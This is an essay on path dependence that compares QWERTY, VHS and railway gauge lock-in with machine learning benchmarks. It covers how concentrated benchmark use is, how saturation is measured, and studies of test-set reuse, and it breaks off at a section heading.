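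This is strong evidence that QWERTY solved a mechanical problem well, but weaker evidence against David, who had already written that Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce jams. David argued that QWERTY spread fastest just as better machines were removing the reason for it. Galbraith and Kay answer that typebars could still collide on the newer machines, and that QWERTY often alternates hands, which speeds up typing. They count alternating hands in the ten most common letter pairs and the five most common triples, and rate QWERTY above Dvorak. But their test covers only 15 short strings and involves no typing, so West's measurements are better evidence on speed.

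Galbraith and Kay also read about 600 letters and other papers from Sholes and his partner, James Densmore, and found almost nothing about the layout. They infer that the partners were protecting a trade secret, but the partners may also have seen the layout as one small fix among many. In one of the few relevant letters, from November 1872, Densmore reported that he was already getting used to the new keyboard by the end of the second letter he typed on it. Switching layouts is easy for someone who looks for each key, but touch typing made it hard, as David's account requires.

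Kay's own evidence includes a probable case of path dependence. Manufacturers adapted QWERTY for Italian, French and German by moving a few letters. In an Italian novel, the four letter pairs that set QWERTY apart from the Italian layout occur 3,375 times, and the four that replaced them occur 3 times. In a Spanish novel, the figures are 1,330 and 1, yet Spanish-speaking countries use QWERTY. Kay tentatively suggests that the Spanish market seemed too small to justify its own layout, and that American exporters then brought the layout already used for English.

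David's claim that the layout outlived its original purpose survives this criticism, as does a modest version of his claim that a better layout exists, with an advantage of perhaps 2% to 10%. The role of touch-typing lessons in QWERTY's victory is plausible but unproven, and the claim that retraining typists repays its cost within ten days is almost certainly false. Without that claim, there is no good evidence that people who already knew QWERTY made a mistake by keeping it. Computers now let people change what each key types for free, but few have. The cost of new machines therefore no longer keeps QWERTY in place, but a typist who switched would still have to learn the new layout and would still find QWERTY on other people's keyboards.

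### Video recorders and coal wagons

Sony's Betamax was the early leader in home video recorders but lost to VHS, a format from another Japanese company, JVC. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975, with cassettes that held one hour. JVC chose a larger cassette for VHS, which held two hours. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the formats differed little except in cassette size, although people often remember Betamax as the better one. A larger cassette holds more tape, so VHS could always offer a longer recording at the same picture quality. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977 RCA brought out a VHS machine that recorded for four hours, long enough for a football game, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax.

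Arthur suggested that VHS won because video shops stocked more films for the more popular format. Puffert reports that this effect was real and explains why Sony finally gave up, but that film rental became important only after VHS was well ahead. Before then, manufacturers and distributors were adopting VHS partly because they saw others doing so. This sequence suggests that VHS overcame Sony's head start through a clear practical advantage, and that network effects then drove Sony's format out of the market. The makers of compact discs and DVDs avoided such a contest by agreeing on a format before they sold anything.

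Britain's small coal wagons are a better example of a costly standard that lasted, though historians disagree about the facts here too. Van Vleck argued that the wagons suited customers who wanted small deliveries and saved them the expense of carting coal by road. Scott replied that few customers benefited, and estimated the large potential savings already described. Much of their disagreement arises because Van Vleck assumed that the collieries would still own the wagons and that the regulations would stay the same, while Scott counted the gains from changing both. The regulations had made sense in the mid-nineteenth century, when they protected wagon owners from the railways. Later they required a railway either to carry an outdated wagon at a set rate or to pay its owner heavy compensation, so scrapping a wagon cost the railway more than it cost society.

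### Railway gauge and the conversion of the US South

One kind of inefficiency in railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is that the common gauge may not be the best. The British engineer George Stephenson took the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the mining tramway where he had learned his trade. He used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for others. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert says many engineers today would prefer a wider gauge than Stephenson's but do not think the gain would justify rebuilding the network.

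The other inefficiency, which Puffert considers much larger, is that regions chose different gauges. Early builders served local traffic and did not foresee that their lines would meet. By the 1870s six gauges were in wide use in North America, and wherever two gauges met, railways had to move goods to another train or change the wagons' wheels. By the 1880s the main division was between the South, which used a 5-foot gauge, and the rest of the country.

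On 31 May and 1 June 1886, the southern railroads moved the rails on 13,000 miles of track to join the national network. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) explains that the railroads already belonged to a cartel, an association through which competitors fixed prices and shared out traffic, and that it gave them a way to coordinate the change. A research summary of the same title, published by the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, adds that the cartel helped them recover the fixed cost of the conversion. Stock prices rose as if investors expected a windfall, especially for railroads at the former break in gauge.

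Customers seem to have gained less than the railroads. Gross finds that a large share of freight moved from steamships to the railroads, but that prices and total shipments did not change on the routes studied. Gross's model suggests that the cartel made the conversion possible and also kept prices from falling. An organisation that can coordinate a switch may therefore do it for its own benefit and keep much of the gain.

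Elsewhere the change took longer or never happened. Britain's Great Western Railway kept its own gauge for more than half a century, until 1892. Spain still has a different gauge from France on most of its network, and an estimated cost of $5 billion has deterred it from converting. Australia and Argentina each have three regional standards. Puffert finds that regions converted quickly where demand for long-distance traffic came early and railways merged or cooperated. They kept different gauges where each gauge had spread over a large area before anyone saw much value in connecting the networks.

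The southern conversion is only a partly encouraging precedent for benchmarks. The South moved to a gauge that the rest of the country already used, so it benefited from the first day, but a field that replaces its benchmark usually moves to one with few published results. Railway history is discouraging for that kind of switch. Wherever a region has settled on a single gauge, it has been one of the earliest gauges, and no significant part of the world has converted to a new gauge because engineers had come to think it better.

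### Experiments on platforms, songs and conventions

Experimenters can run a small market many times and decide in advance which option is better, whereas historians can't rerun the 1890s to see whether another keyboard would have won.

Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, ran an experiment in which people chose between two competing platforms and benefited from being where others were. According to a summary from Hossain's university, HKUST (2010), the market always went to the superior platform, even when the inferior one had a head start. Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, found the same when the platforms differed mainly in quality, even where theory would have allowed both to survive.

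The result depends on the set-up. Other experimenters used Hossain's software to repeat the design closely and found that groups did worse when the inferior platform began with a monopoly. Small groups can therefore get stuck too, although the original experiments show that a head start does not always trap them.

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) tested whether early popularity decides which products win. They set up a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers split the rest into eight groups, called "worlds", whose download counts all started at zero. These visitors also saw how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. The researchers measured a song's quality by how often visitors who couldn't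 see the counts downloaded it.

Different songs became the most popular in different worlds. One song that ranked 26th among independent listeners came first in one world and 40th in another. Popular songs received a larger share of the downloads when visitors could see the counts, and a still larger share when the website listed songs by popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. In a follow-up, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed visitors false counts that reversed the ranking. Many songs kept some of their undeserved popularity, while the best ones gradually recovered.

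These visitors were probably treating popularity as a sign of quality, since a song doesn't become more useful when strangers download it. Researchers may do the same when they pick a benchmark they have seen in many papers. If so, a benchmark's early history would matter even before researchers need to compare their results with earlier ones. Chance would decide which benchmark became popular mainly where the candidates were of similar quality.

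Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) tested how large a minority it takes to overturn an established convention. They put people into online groups of 20 to 30, showed random pairs of them a picture of a face, and paid both if they typed the same name for it. Each group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then introduced confederates who always used a different name, whatever their partners did. When the confederates made up at least about a quarter of the group, most of the others switched to the new name. Smaller minorities had little effect.

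The threshold of a quarter does not apply everywhere. Neither name was better, so the minority could win people over only by persisting, and a visibly better alternative might need fewer people. On the other hand, the confederates did not care about the money they lost by failing to match. A doctoral student whose papers are rejected for reporting results only on an unfamiliar test would find it much harder to persist.

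James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler (2021) studied a situation closer to that of an ageing benchmark. Their groups adopted a norm that suited most members at first, but preferences gradually changed until the norm was harmful. Anyone who abandoned it early was penalised for acting differently from the others. A threshold model, which compares the benefit of abandoning the norm with that penalty, correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would do so. Many groups kept the norm, often even when members set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Groups did better when the experimenters helped members see that the others would also benefit from a change.

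This seems to conflict with Hossain and Morgan's results, but the participants faced different problems. Hossain and Morgan's could see from the start that one platform was better, whereas Andreoni's had to notice that a norm had stopped being useful, guess whether others had noticed too, and risk a penalty if they were wrong. Researchers with a saturated or faulty test face much the same uncertainty.

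### Why a research field is harder to move than a small group

People in a laboratory can usually work out what each option pays, while researchers have to judge for themselves whether a new test is better and may disagree for years about what it measures. A participant who chooses badly in a platform experiment loses one round and can choose again in the next, but a researcher may lose months of work and a publication. Laboratory groups are also much smaller than research fields. Two people are a quarter of a group of eight, and they may change the outcome simply by trying something new. A quarter of a field with 10,000 authors is 2,500 people, most of whom have never met.

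The participants in the platform experiments also have no software built around the old platform and no earlier results they want readers to remember. A laboratory whose systems lead the old ranking, however, has a reason to defend it.

A field has some advantages because researchers can talk to each other, report two tests side by side and ask conferences or funders for a common rule. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what makes switching easier or harder than about how often real fields get stuck.

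### What has helped people leave a standard

A visible gain does most to help people leave an established standard. Anyone who wanted to record a football game could understand why VHS's four hours were better than Betamax's two, and buyers deserted Betamax even though it had come first. A typist could not easily notice the Dvorak keyboard's 4% advantage, and would have had to practise for weeks before seeing any gain at all. Andreoni's results indicate that people also need to know that others see the gain. For a benchmark, the equivalent would be a public demonstration that the old test ranks systems wrongly and the new one does not.

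An old standard can also become visibly worse. Puffert describes farmers who wanted to control pests with predatory insects but could not, because pesticide drifted from their neighbours' fields and killed the insects. Persuading every farmer in a district to stop spraying was often too difficult. In some places the deadlock ended when the pests became resistant to the chemicals, which made spraying less attractive to everyone at once. Saturation may likewise make a test set less attractive to all its users at once.

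Where no user gains by moving first, somebody has to coordinate. A cartel could do this for the southern railroads, and nationalisation put the British coal wagons under a single owner who could do the same. Both coordinators could also deal with the uneven costs of the change, the cartel by helping members recover their spending and the single owner by holding both the losers and the winners. The federal government's review of Dvorak's keyboard shows the risk in relying on a coordinator. If its evidence is doubtful, it can keep an old standard or impose a worse one, so it needs good tests of the alternatives before it acts.

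A converter between an old standard and a new one makes it easier to switch alone. Liebowitz and Margolis point out in Reason that users of the operating system DOS could move to Windows and keep their computers, while moving to Apple's Macintosh meant replacing much of their hardware. Most chose Windows. Score linking, which places results from different tests on one scale, could do the same for benchmarks by letting researchers compare a new system with old ones that were never run on the new test. But railways that can change a wagon's wheels at a border have less reason to unify the gauge, and a field that can easily translate scores may likewise keep several tests in use indefinitely.

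New users have no old skills or equipment to lose, but this helps only if they can do without the old network. Railway builders in newly opened regions often tried wider or narrower gauges, while those who built next to an existing line nearly always copied it. The first offices to buy typewriters could have chosen any keyboard. Today's children could also learn any layout, but they will have to use other people's machines. A newcomer to an established research area is in the same position as these children. A new area, where nobody has published scores yet, is a much better place to introduce a better test.

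## Counts of which benchmarks researchers use

If researchers are locked into their benchmarks, their published papers should show them concentrating on a few tests and using them for years. Much of the counting of benchmark use has relied on Papers With Code, a now-closed website where volunteers and automatic searches linked papers to tasks and datasets.

### Concentration on a few datasets

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues were the first to count dataset use across all of machine learning. They sorted 26,691 papers from the website into 133 task communities, such as face recognition and image generation, and studied how usage changed from 2015 to 2020. These papers used 2,063 datasets a total of 49,008 times. Some of these uses may be only mentions, because the website's search linked a paper to any dataset the paper named several times.

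To measure concentration, they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 when papers use all of a task's datasets equally often and close to 1 when nearly all of them use the same one. If *n* is the number of datasets, *xᵢ* the number of papers that use dataset *i*, and *x̄* the average number of uses, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²x̄).

This formula cannot give more than (n − 1)/n, so Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by n/(n − 1) to avoid understating concentration in tasks with few datasets.

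Suppose a task has four datasets with 64, 20, 8 and 8 uses. The differences between the six possible pairs add up to 180, and the formula counts each pair twice, so G = 360 ÷ (2 × 16 × 25) = 0.45. The correction raises this to 0.45 × 4/3 = 0.60.

The median task in 2020 also had a coefficient of 0.60. After adjusting for each task's size and age, the statistical model estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. In the four-dataset example, a rise of that size would take the leading dataset from about 57 uses in 100 to 64, with the extra uses coming from the two smallest. Most of the concentration in 2020 therefore already existed in 2015.

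Concentration grew more slowly in language research than elsewhere, and in some versions of the model it did not grow at all. Koch and colleagues suggest that language communities may be larger and more coherent, or that text may be easier to collect and label than other data, but they leave the question open. If easier data collection and labeling is the reason, the difficulty of making new benchmarks helps explain why researchers in other areas keep using existing ones.

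The popular datasets also came from few institutions. Twelve, most of them Western universities and companies, had introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all uses. The number would fall to seven if the count included CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular image datasets whose origin was missing from the database of institutions.

### What the Gini coefficient leaves out

The coefficient measures how unequal the shares are, but not which dataset has the largest share. A field that moved together to a new dataset every year, and so was not locked in, could have the same high coefficient as a field that had used one dataset for twenty years.

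New datasets that few researchers use also raise the coefficient. Adding four datasets with one use each to the example above raises the corrected value from 0.60 to 0.77, even though the most-used dataset's share falls from 64% to 62%. Koch and colleagues excluded datasets used only by their creators, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

The effect is probably much larger now, because researchers publish far more tests. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) used a language model to find papers that introduced or substantially updated a test for large language models.

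| Year | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a new or updated test | 160 | 861 | 2,735 | 5,277 | 5,734 |

The 2026 figure is about 24 papers a day. Wang counted tests on offer, whether or not anyone else used them, so the figures don't measure adoption. But they do rule out a shortage of alternatives as a general reason for staying with an old test. Having so many candidates may even make it harder to switch, since researchers who agree that a test is no longer useful still have to agree on a replacement. About 95% of the 2026 papers still used the traditional form of a benchmark, a fixed collection of items, tasks or starting states.

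Research on geospatial foundation models (general-purpose models trained on satellite images and similar data) has the opposite problem. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) found 401 benchmarks in 152 papers. The Gini coefficient was 0.51, not far below the median of 0.60 for the 133 tasks. Yet the three most popular benchmarks made up only 10.6% of all evaluations, and 50 of the 143 papers that could be compared used none of the top ten. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025, while the Gini coefficient hardly changed after 2023.

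Even papers that used the same benchmark often reported different scores. Corley and colleagues found 252 cases in which two or more papers seemed to have tested the same model on the same benchmark in the same way. In 47 of them, the reported scores differed by at least 5 points, and one model scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another. Corley and colleagues call this a coordination failure and recommend a shared core of tests. As with lock-in, no laboratory can fix the problem alone, but here researchers would gain from concentrating more on the same benchmarks.

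### How tests catch on and fall out of use

Most benchmarks never become popular enough to lock anyone in. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) traced 3,765 computer vision and language benchmarks through Papers With Code. Only 1,935, or 51%, had results from three or more dates. The top 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as all other language datasets combined, and the top 5% of computer vision datasets appeared in as many as all other computer vision datasets combined.

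For benchmarks with a longer record, Ott and colleagues plotted how the best score changed over time and grouped the curves by shape. Of 1,079 curves, 460 rose fairly steadily, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat for a while before a sudden jump. A flat curve may mean that scores have reached the ceiling, methods have stopped improving, or researchers have lost interest and stopped submitting results, so the 378 flattened curves can't be taken as a count of saturated benchmarks. The 241 late jumps are evidence that a stagnated test can become useful again.

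Ott's group counted a benchmark as disbanded once it had no further results. They found very few disbanded benchmarks before 2020 and more afterwards. The low early count is weak evidence that benchmarks persist, because most of them dated from 2015 or later and had had little time to go out of use. The data also ended in mid-2022, so some benchmarks that seemed to have been disbanded in 2021 may have had new results later.

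More recent counts show that a dominant benchmark can lose users. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the datasets from more than 100,000 papers at 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs released in 2009, was long the leading benchmark in computer vision. Its use peaked in 2022, and its share fell faster than its count because the number of papers surveyed grew by half over the next two years. Use of MMLU and of two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, rose sharply from 2023.

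ImageNet's decline counts against permanent lock-in to a test set, but it doesn't show that researchers replaced ImageNet with a better test of the same ability. Many of them had turned to language models, which ImageNet doesn't test. A field can thus stop using a benchmark because it loses interest in the task, while those who still work on the task may keep using it. Counts within image classification alone would show whether researchers there kept using ImageNet.

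### How many benchmarks have saturated

Akhtar and colleagues rated 29 of 60 language benchmarks as highly saturated with an index that compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance could produce. For scores *s₁* and *s₅* on a test of *n* items, the steps are

effective sample size: m = √n

standard error: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ m]

relative gap: R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

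saturation index = exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the five systems tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. A value of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation, and a value of at least 0.9 counts as very high.

Suppose the best system scores 0.92 and the fifth-best 0.90 on 1,000 items. The effective sample size is about 32, so the standard error is 0.072, the relative gap is 0.28 and the index is 0.93, which is very high saturation. If the formula used all 1,000 items, the standard error would be 0.013, the relative gap 1.56 and the index 0.09, which is low saturation.

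Akhtar and colleagues discount the sample size because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and without a discount the largest would almost automatically look unsaturated. But treating 1,000 questions as 32 assumes that scores are much noisier than the choice of questions alone would make them. Some extra noise is likely because leaderboards often run the same test differently, but the size of the discount is a compromise, not an estimate of that noise.

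The choice also matters for real benchmarks. The table shows the published index for five of them, and the last column shows the result of the same formula without the discount.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Published index | Index without the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
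| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

LiveBench has the highest index, even though its developers update it regularly and its best systems scored only about 79%. This combination makes it a case of stagnation.

The undiscounted index can also be wrong. By the usual 95% standard, the difference between two systems that score about 0.9 on 1,000 items is statistically significant only if it is at least about 2.5 points. The systems in the example are 2 points apart, so they tie by this standard, but the undiscounted index rates saturation as low. The published index overstates saturation on large tests. On 1,000 items, it gives a high saturation rating for any gap up to about 4.3 points. It agrees with the 95% standard only for tests of about 116 items.

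When Akhtar and colleagues removed the discount, the order of the benchmarks changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 11 of the 60 stayed in the same category. Their finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated therefore depends on the discount.

### What goes with saturation

Age and test size had the most consistent links with the index. Larger tests do separate systems better, but the formula also guarantees some link with size, because it gives scores of 0.92 and 0.90 an index of 0.98 on 100 items and 0.46 on 100,000.

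Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant. Age did stand out in a statistical model that considered all the properties together, but with about nine kinds of property and only 60 benchmarks, such a model can easily pick up chance associations. The high rate among the newest benchmarks may matter more, since it suggests that a field that replaces a saturated benchmark often has to replace the new one soon.

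*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, is an extreme case. Its developers chose questions on which a set of models available on 24 August 2026 would score between 46.9% and 74.6%. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard scored above that range, and the best reached 91.6%. The developers conclude that the stated difficulty was accurate for about six weeks but that the test will separate models for much longer, because scores still ranged from 0 to 91.6%. However, that range includes many weak models, and a test can separate weak models from strong ones long after it has stopped separating the strongest from each other.

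Keeping test items secret seemed to make no difference to saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues advise developers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if all four had escaped saturation, chance alone would produce that result about 6% of the time, so a sample this small could hardly have revealed a benefit. Secrecy may also keep contamination from inflating scores, whether or not it prevents saturation.

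Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Some, such as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, still separated the leading systems after years of use. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the crowdsourced tests were older on average and the groups were small. Multilingual tests also looked more durable than English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average, which explains most of the difference.

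The sample cannot show how long researchers keep using a test after it saturates, because tests that everyone had abandoned were unlikely to be included. Each benchmark needed an up-to-date leaderboard, and those taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of those reports. The sample does show that faulty tests often stay in use. Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented problems, such as wrong answers, ambiguous items or contamination, although the count does not separate minor faults from serious ones.

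### Other explanations for concentration

Cohen and Marcireau (2026), in *LAND*, examined 423 datasets for neuromorphic engineering, which builds sensors and computers modelled on the nervous system. The Gini coefficient for citations of these datasets reached a high of 0.65 in 2025, and the median paper cited only one of them. Citations are only a rough measure of use. Cohen and Marcireau note that 0.65 is similar to the coefficient for scientific citations in general. If citations are just as unequal where nobody needs to compare scores, the inequality among datasets is not by itself evidence of a network effect.

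People may also favour a test because it is good or because they trust its makers. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) looked at 31 safety benchmarks for language models and found that those with a more prominent best-known author tended to receive more citations per day, with a correlation of 0.71. Prominent authors may make better tests, or their names may attract users whatever the quality, and Chu and colleagues say their data can't separate the two. Popularity doesn't guarantee quality, since the makers of two of the eight leading face recognition datasets had withdrawn them by the time Koch's group counted their uses.

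Convenience also matters. Benchmarks with code that ran received more citations than those without accessible code, while measures of code quality made no detectable difference. Only 39% of the 31 benchmarks had code that ran without changes, so a researcher who tried an unfamiliar one could expect to spend hours repairing it. This work makes switching benchmarks harder, and better software could reduce it for individual users.

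Concentration can also be healthy. Koch and colleagues point out that a community has to work intensively on a test to find out whether it is valid, and has to agree on a measure to see progress. They add that only a few institutions can obtain certain kinds of data, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars. Sharing those datasets is cheaper than having every group collect its own. The geospatial papers also show how hard it is to compare systems when every group picks its own tests.

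The counts that come closest to measuring lock-in show how often papers borrow datasets made for other tasks. In the median computer vision task, 53.3% of the datasets had been made for that task, but papers used borrowed datasets 71.9% of the time. Only 7.5% of image generation papers used a dataset designed for image generation. One would expect this if reviewers valued a familiar dataset more than a well-suited one. In the median language task, papers borrowed only 27.4% of the time.

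A borrowed dataset may be the better choice if it is larger or cleaner than the purpose-built one. Some borrowing was also less careless than the count implies, because the count includes old images to which researchers had added labels for the new task. Distinguishing lock-in from good judgement would require testing the same systems on both kinds of dataset and checking whether the borrowed ones give the wrong ranking.

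## Experiments on whether old test sets give wrong rankings

Lock-in does harm only if a better alternative exists. To look for such harm, several research groups have checked old benchmarks against new test items.

An old test can mislead its users in three ways. It can give wrong scores, rank systems in the wrong order, or rank them correctly on an ability other than the one that matters. There is strong evidence that scores are wrong. In image classification, the rankings are mostly right, except among systems that are nearly tied. Rankings of language models are less reliable. Some tests clearly measure the wrong ability, but nobody knows how common such tests are.

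### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers for almost ten years on the same test images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. The classifiers might have adapted to those particular images, a problem called adaptive overfitting. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets in the same way as the old ones (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

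The researchers took 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images from the larger collection that its creators had used, and 10,000 new ImageNet images from the photo site Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Two of them labelled the CIFAR-10 images under the original instructions. For ImageNet, they hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, as the original team had done. They ran classifiers developed over a decade on both the old and new images.

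Every system did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the drop equaled about five years of progress. But the ranking of the systems hardly changed, as these ImageNet results show.

| System | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
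| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

A straight line fits the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

A system that was one point better on the old images was about 1.11 points better on the new ones. For CIFAR-10, the figure was about 1.69 points. The newest systems lost the least accuracy on the new images. If adaptation to the old images had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, because their developers had the most earlier results to build on. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that reuse had inflated all scores by a similar amount, but that would not change the rankings.

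The new images were probably just harder. Recht and colleagues recorded how many workers picked each image as an example of its class, and used these counts to build three versions of the new ImageNet test. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on images that workers picked about as often as the old ones. It fell by only 3.2 points on images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and rose by 2.1 points on the images they picked most often. All three versions had correct labels and came from the same pool, yet average accuracy varied between them by about as much as accuracy varies among all the neural networks since AlexNet. Shirali and Hardt (2025), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, likewise found that systems trained on ImageNet do much worse on images selected by caption alone. They attribute this to people tending to pick stereotypical images when they choose by looking.

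Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall while the order stays the same. Suppose each system has a skill *s*, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the chance of a right answer depends only on skill minus difficulty, then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) ÷ √(1 + σ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1 and μ = 0, systems with skills of 1.5 and 1.0 score 86% and 76%. If μ rises to 0.5, they score 76% and 64%, and the better system still leads. The order is safe in this model because each system has only one skill. If one system were better at dogs and another at vehicles, a different mix of images could reverse them.

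Even in these results, the ranking was least reliable among the top systems, which researchers care about most. PNASNet and NASNet were 0.4 points apart on the old images and tied on the new ones. Researchers often claim the state of the art on gaps that small, so a test can rank 60 systems well overall without identifying the best one.

### Why heavy reuse did so little damage

Statistical theory gives good reason to worry about reusing test sets. If researchers chose 10,000 systems before seeing any results on a 10,000-item test, a standard bound gives a 95% chance that every score would be within about 2.5 points of its true value. The guarantee no longer holds if they use each score to design the next system. In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack that exploits this weakness in tests with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those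 that beat chance, and combines them by majority vote. The undeserved gain in score grows with the square root of the ratio of submissions to test items.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) looked for this kind of damage in 120 contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions. Kaggle usually divides each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the contest, so they can adapt to the public part. They see their private scores, which decide the winner, only at the end. Since both parts normally come from the same pool, harder items can't explain a gap between the two scores, although they could for ImageNet.

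In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, some with tens of thousands of submissions, public and private scores nearly always agreed closely. Even among the top tenth of submissions, overfitting was typically below one point. The five contests with larger gaps all had unusual test sets. One had not been split at random, another took its data from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private part of 90 to 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 items to protect against overfitting. They did not study changes in rank, because contestants with almost equal scores can swap places by chance.

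Hardt, who also worked on the Kaggle study, helped develop two explanations for why reusing test sets does so little harm. One is that researchers mostly build on results that beat the previous best and ignore the rest, so they learn little about the test set from each attempt. Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard, the Ladder, that enforces this by announcing a new score only if it clearly beats the best so far. They suggest that research communities follow a similar rule without meaning to.

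The other explanation is that systems resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* reports that ImageNet systems agree in their predictions far more than their accuracy alone would imply. If two systems make nearly the same mistakes, testing both is hardly more likely to produce a high score by luck than testing one. Recht and colleagues also saw many shared errors on CIFAR-10, but could not tell which explanation mattered more.

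*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) examines what happens when developers deliberately tune on test data. The researchers trained 36,000 models on two image tests and three tasks from GLUE, a suite of language tests, with eight designs for each test. In each of 30 runs, they made a new split of the data and trained every design with 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. They then picked the best combination either by its score on separate validation data, the accepted method, or by its score on the test set itself.

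Choosing settings on the test set raised average scores by between 0.1 and 2.8 points. When Fregonara and colleagues did this for every design, only 2 of the 40 overtook a rival, and in both cases the scores were so close that chance could have decided the order. When they did it for one design but not its rivals, 18 of the 40 overtook a rival. Choosing settings this way therefore did little harm to the ranking as long as it was done for every design. However, they tried only a mild form of tuning, and a developer who used each result to choose the next settings might gain more.

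### Whether another dataset would have picked the same winners

The new ImageNet test used the same classes and the same kind of photographs as the old one. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked in *ImageNot* whether a very different dataset would have led researchers to the same systems. Their dataset has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, like ImageNet, but shares none of its classes. Software selected the images from a web crawl by comparing captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels. The two datasets look so different that a neural network could classify images by dataset with 97% accuracy.

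Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine architectures, or network designs, from scratch on ImageNot, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022). They fixed the amount of tuning in advance and made it the same for every design, so that they couldn't keep adjusting the training until the expected order appeared. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in the same order. The relative size of each improvement also matched, with the best design scoring about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet on both datasets.

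If almost any large and varied set of images would have favoured the same designs, as this result suggests, then ImageNet's dominance was harmless in that respect. This would be first-degree path dependence in Liebowitz and Margolis's terms.

But all nine designs were milestones that had already succeeded on ImageNet, so the experiment can't show what became of ideas that researchers dropped because they did badly there. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) comes closer to showing this, because it used 500 randomly generated designs, each trained from scratch on every dataset. Designs that did well on ImageNet also did well on pictures of insects, but they tended to do worse than the others on a power-line dataset. Even an accurate ImageNet ranking would have misled someone choosing a network for the power-line job.

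Later progress on ImageNet also seems to have brought little benefit in some practical tasks. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) examined designs that came after VGG, a 2014 network. The later designs brought larger gains on only two of the datasets, wildlife photographs from camera traps and microscope images of human proteins. Even there, each extra point on ImageNet went with only about 0.11 points on the wildlife photographs and 0.29 on the protein images. These findings are compatible with those from ImageNot, which is itself a large collection of varied web images, because a ranking can carry over to another general-purpose dataset and still be a poor guide to a specialised task.

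### When wrong labels change the order

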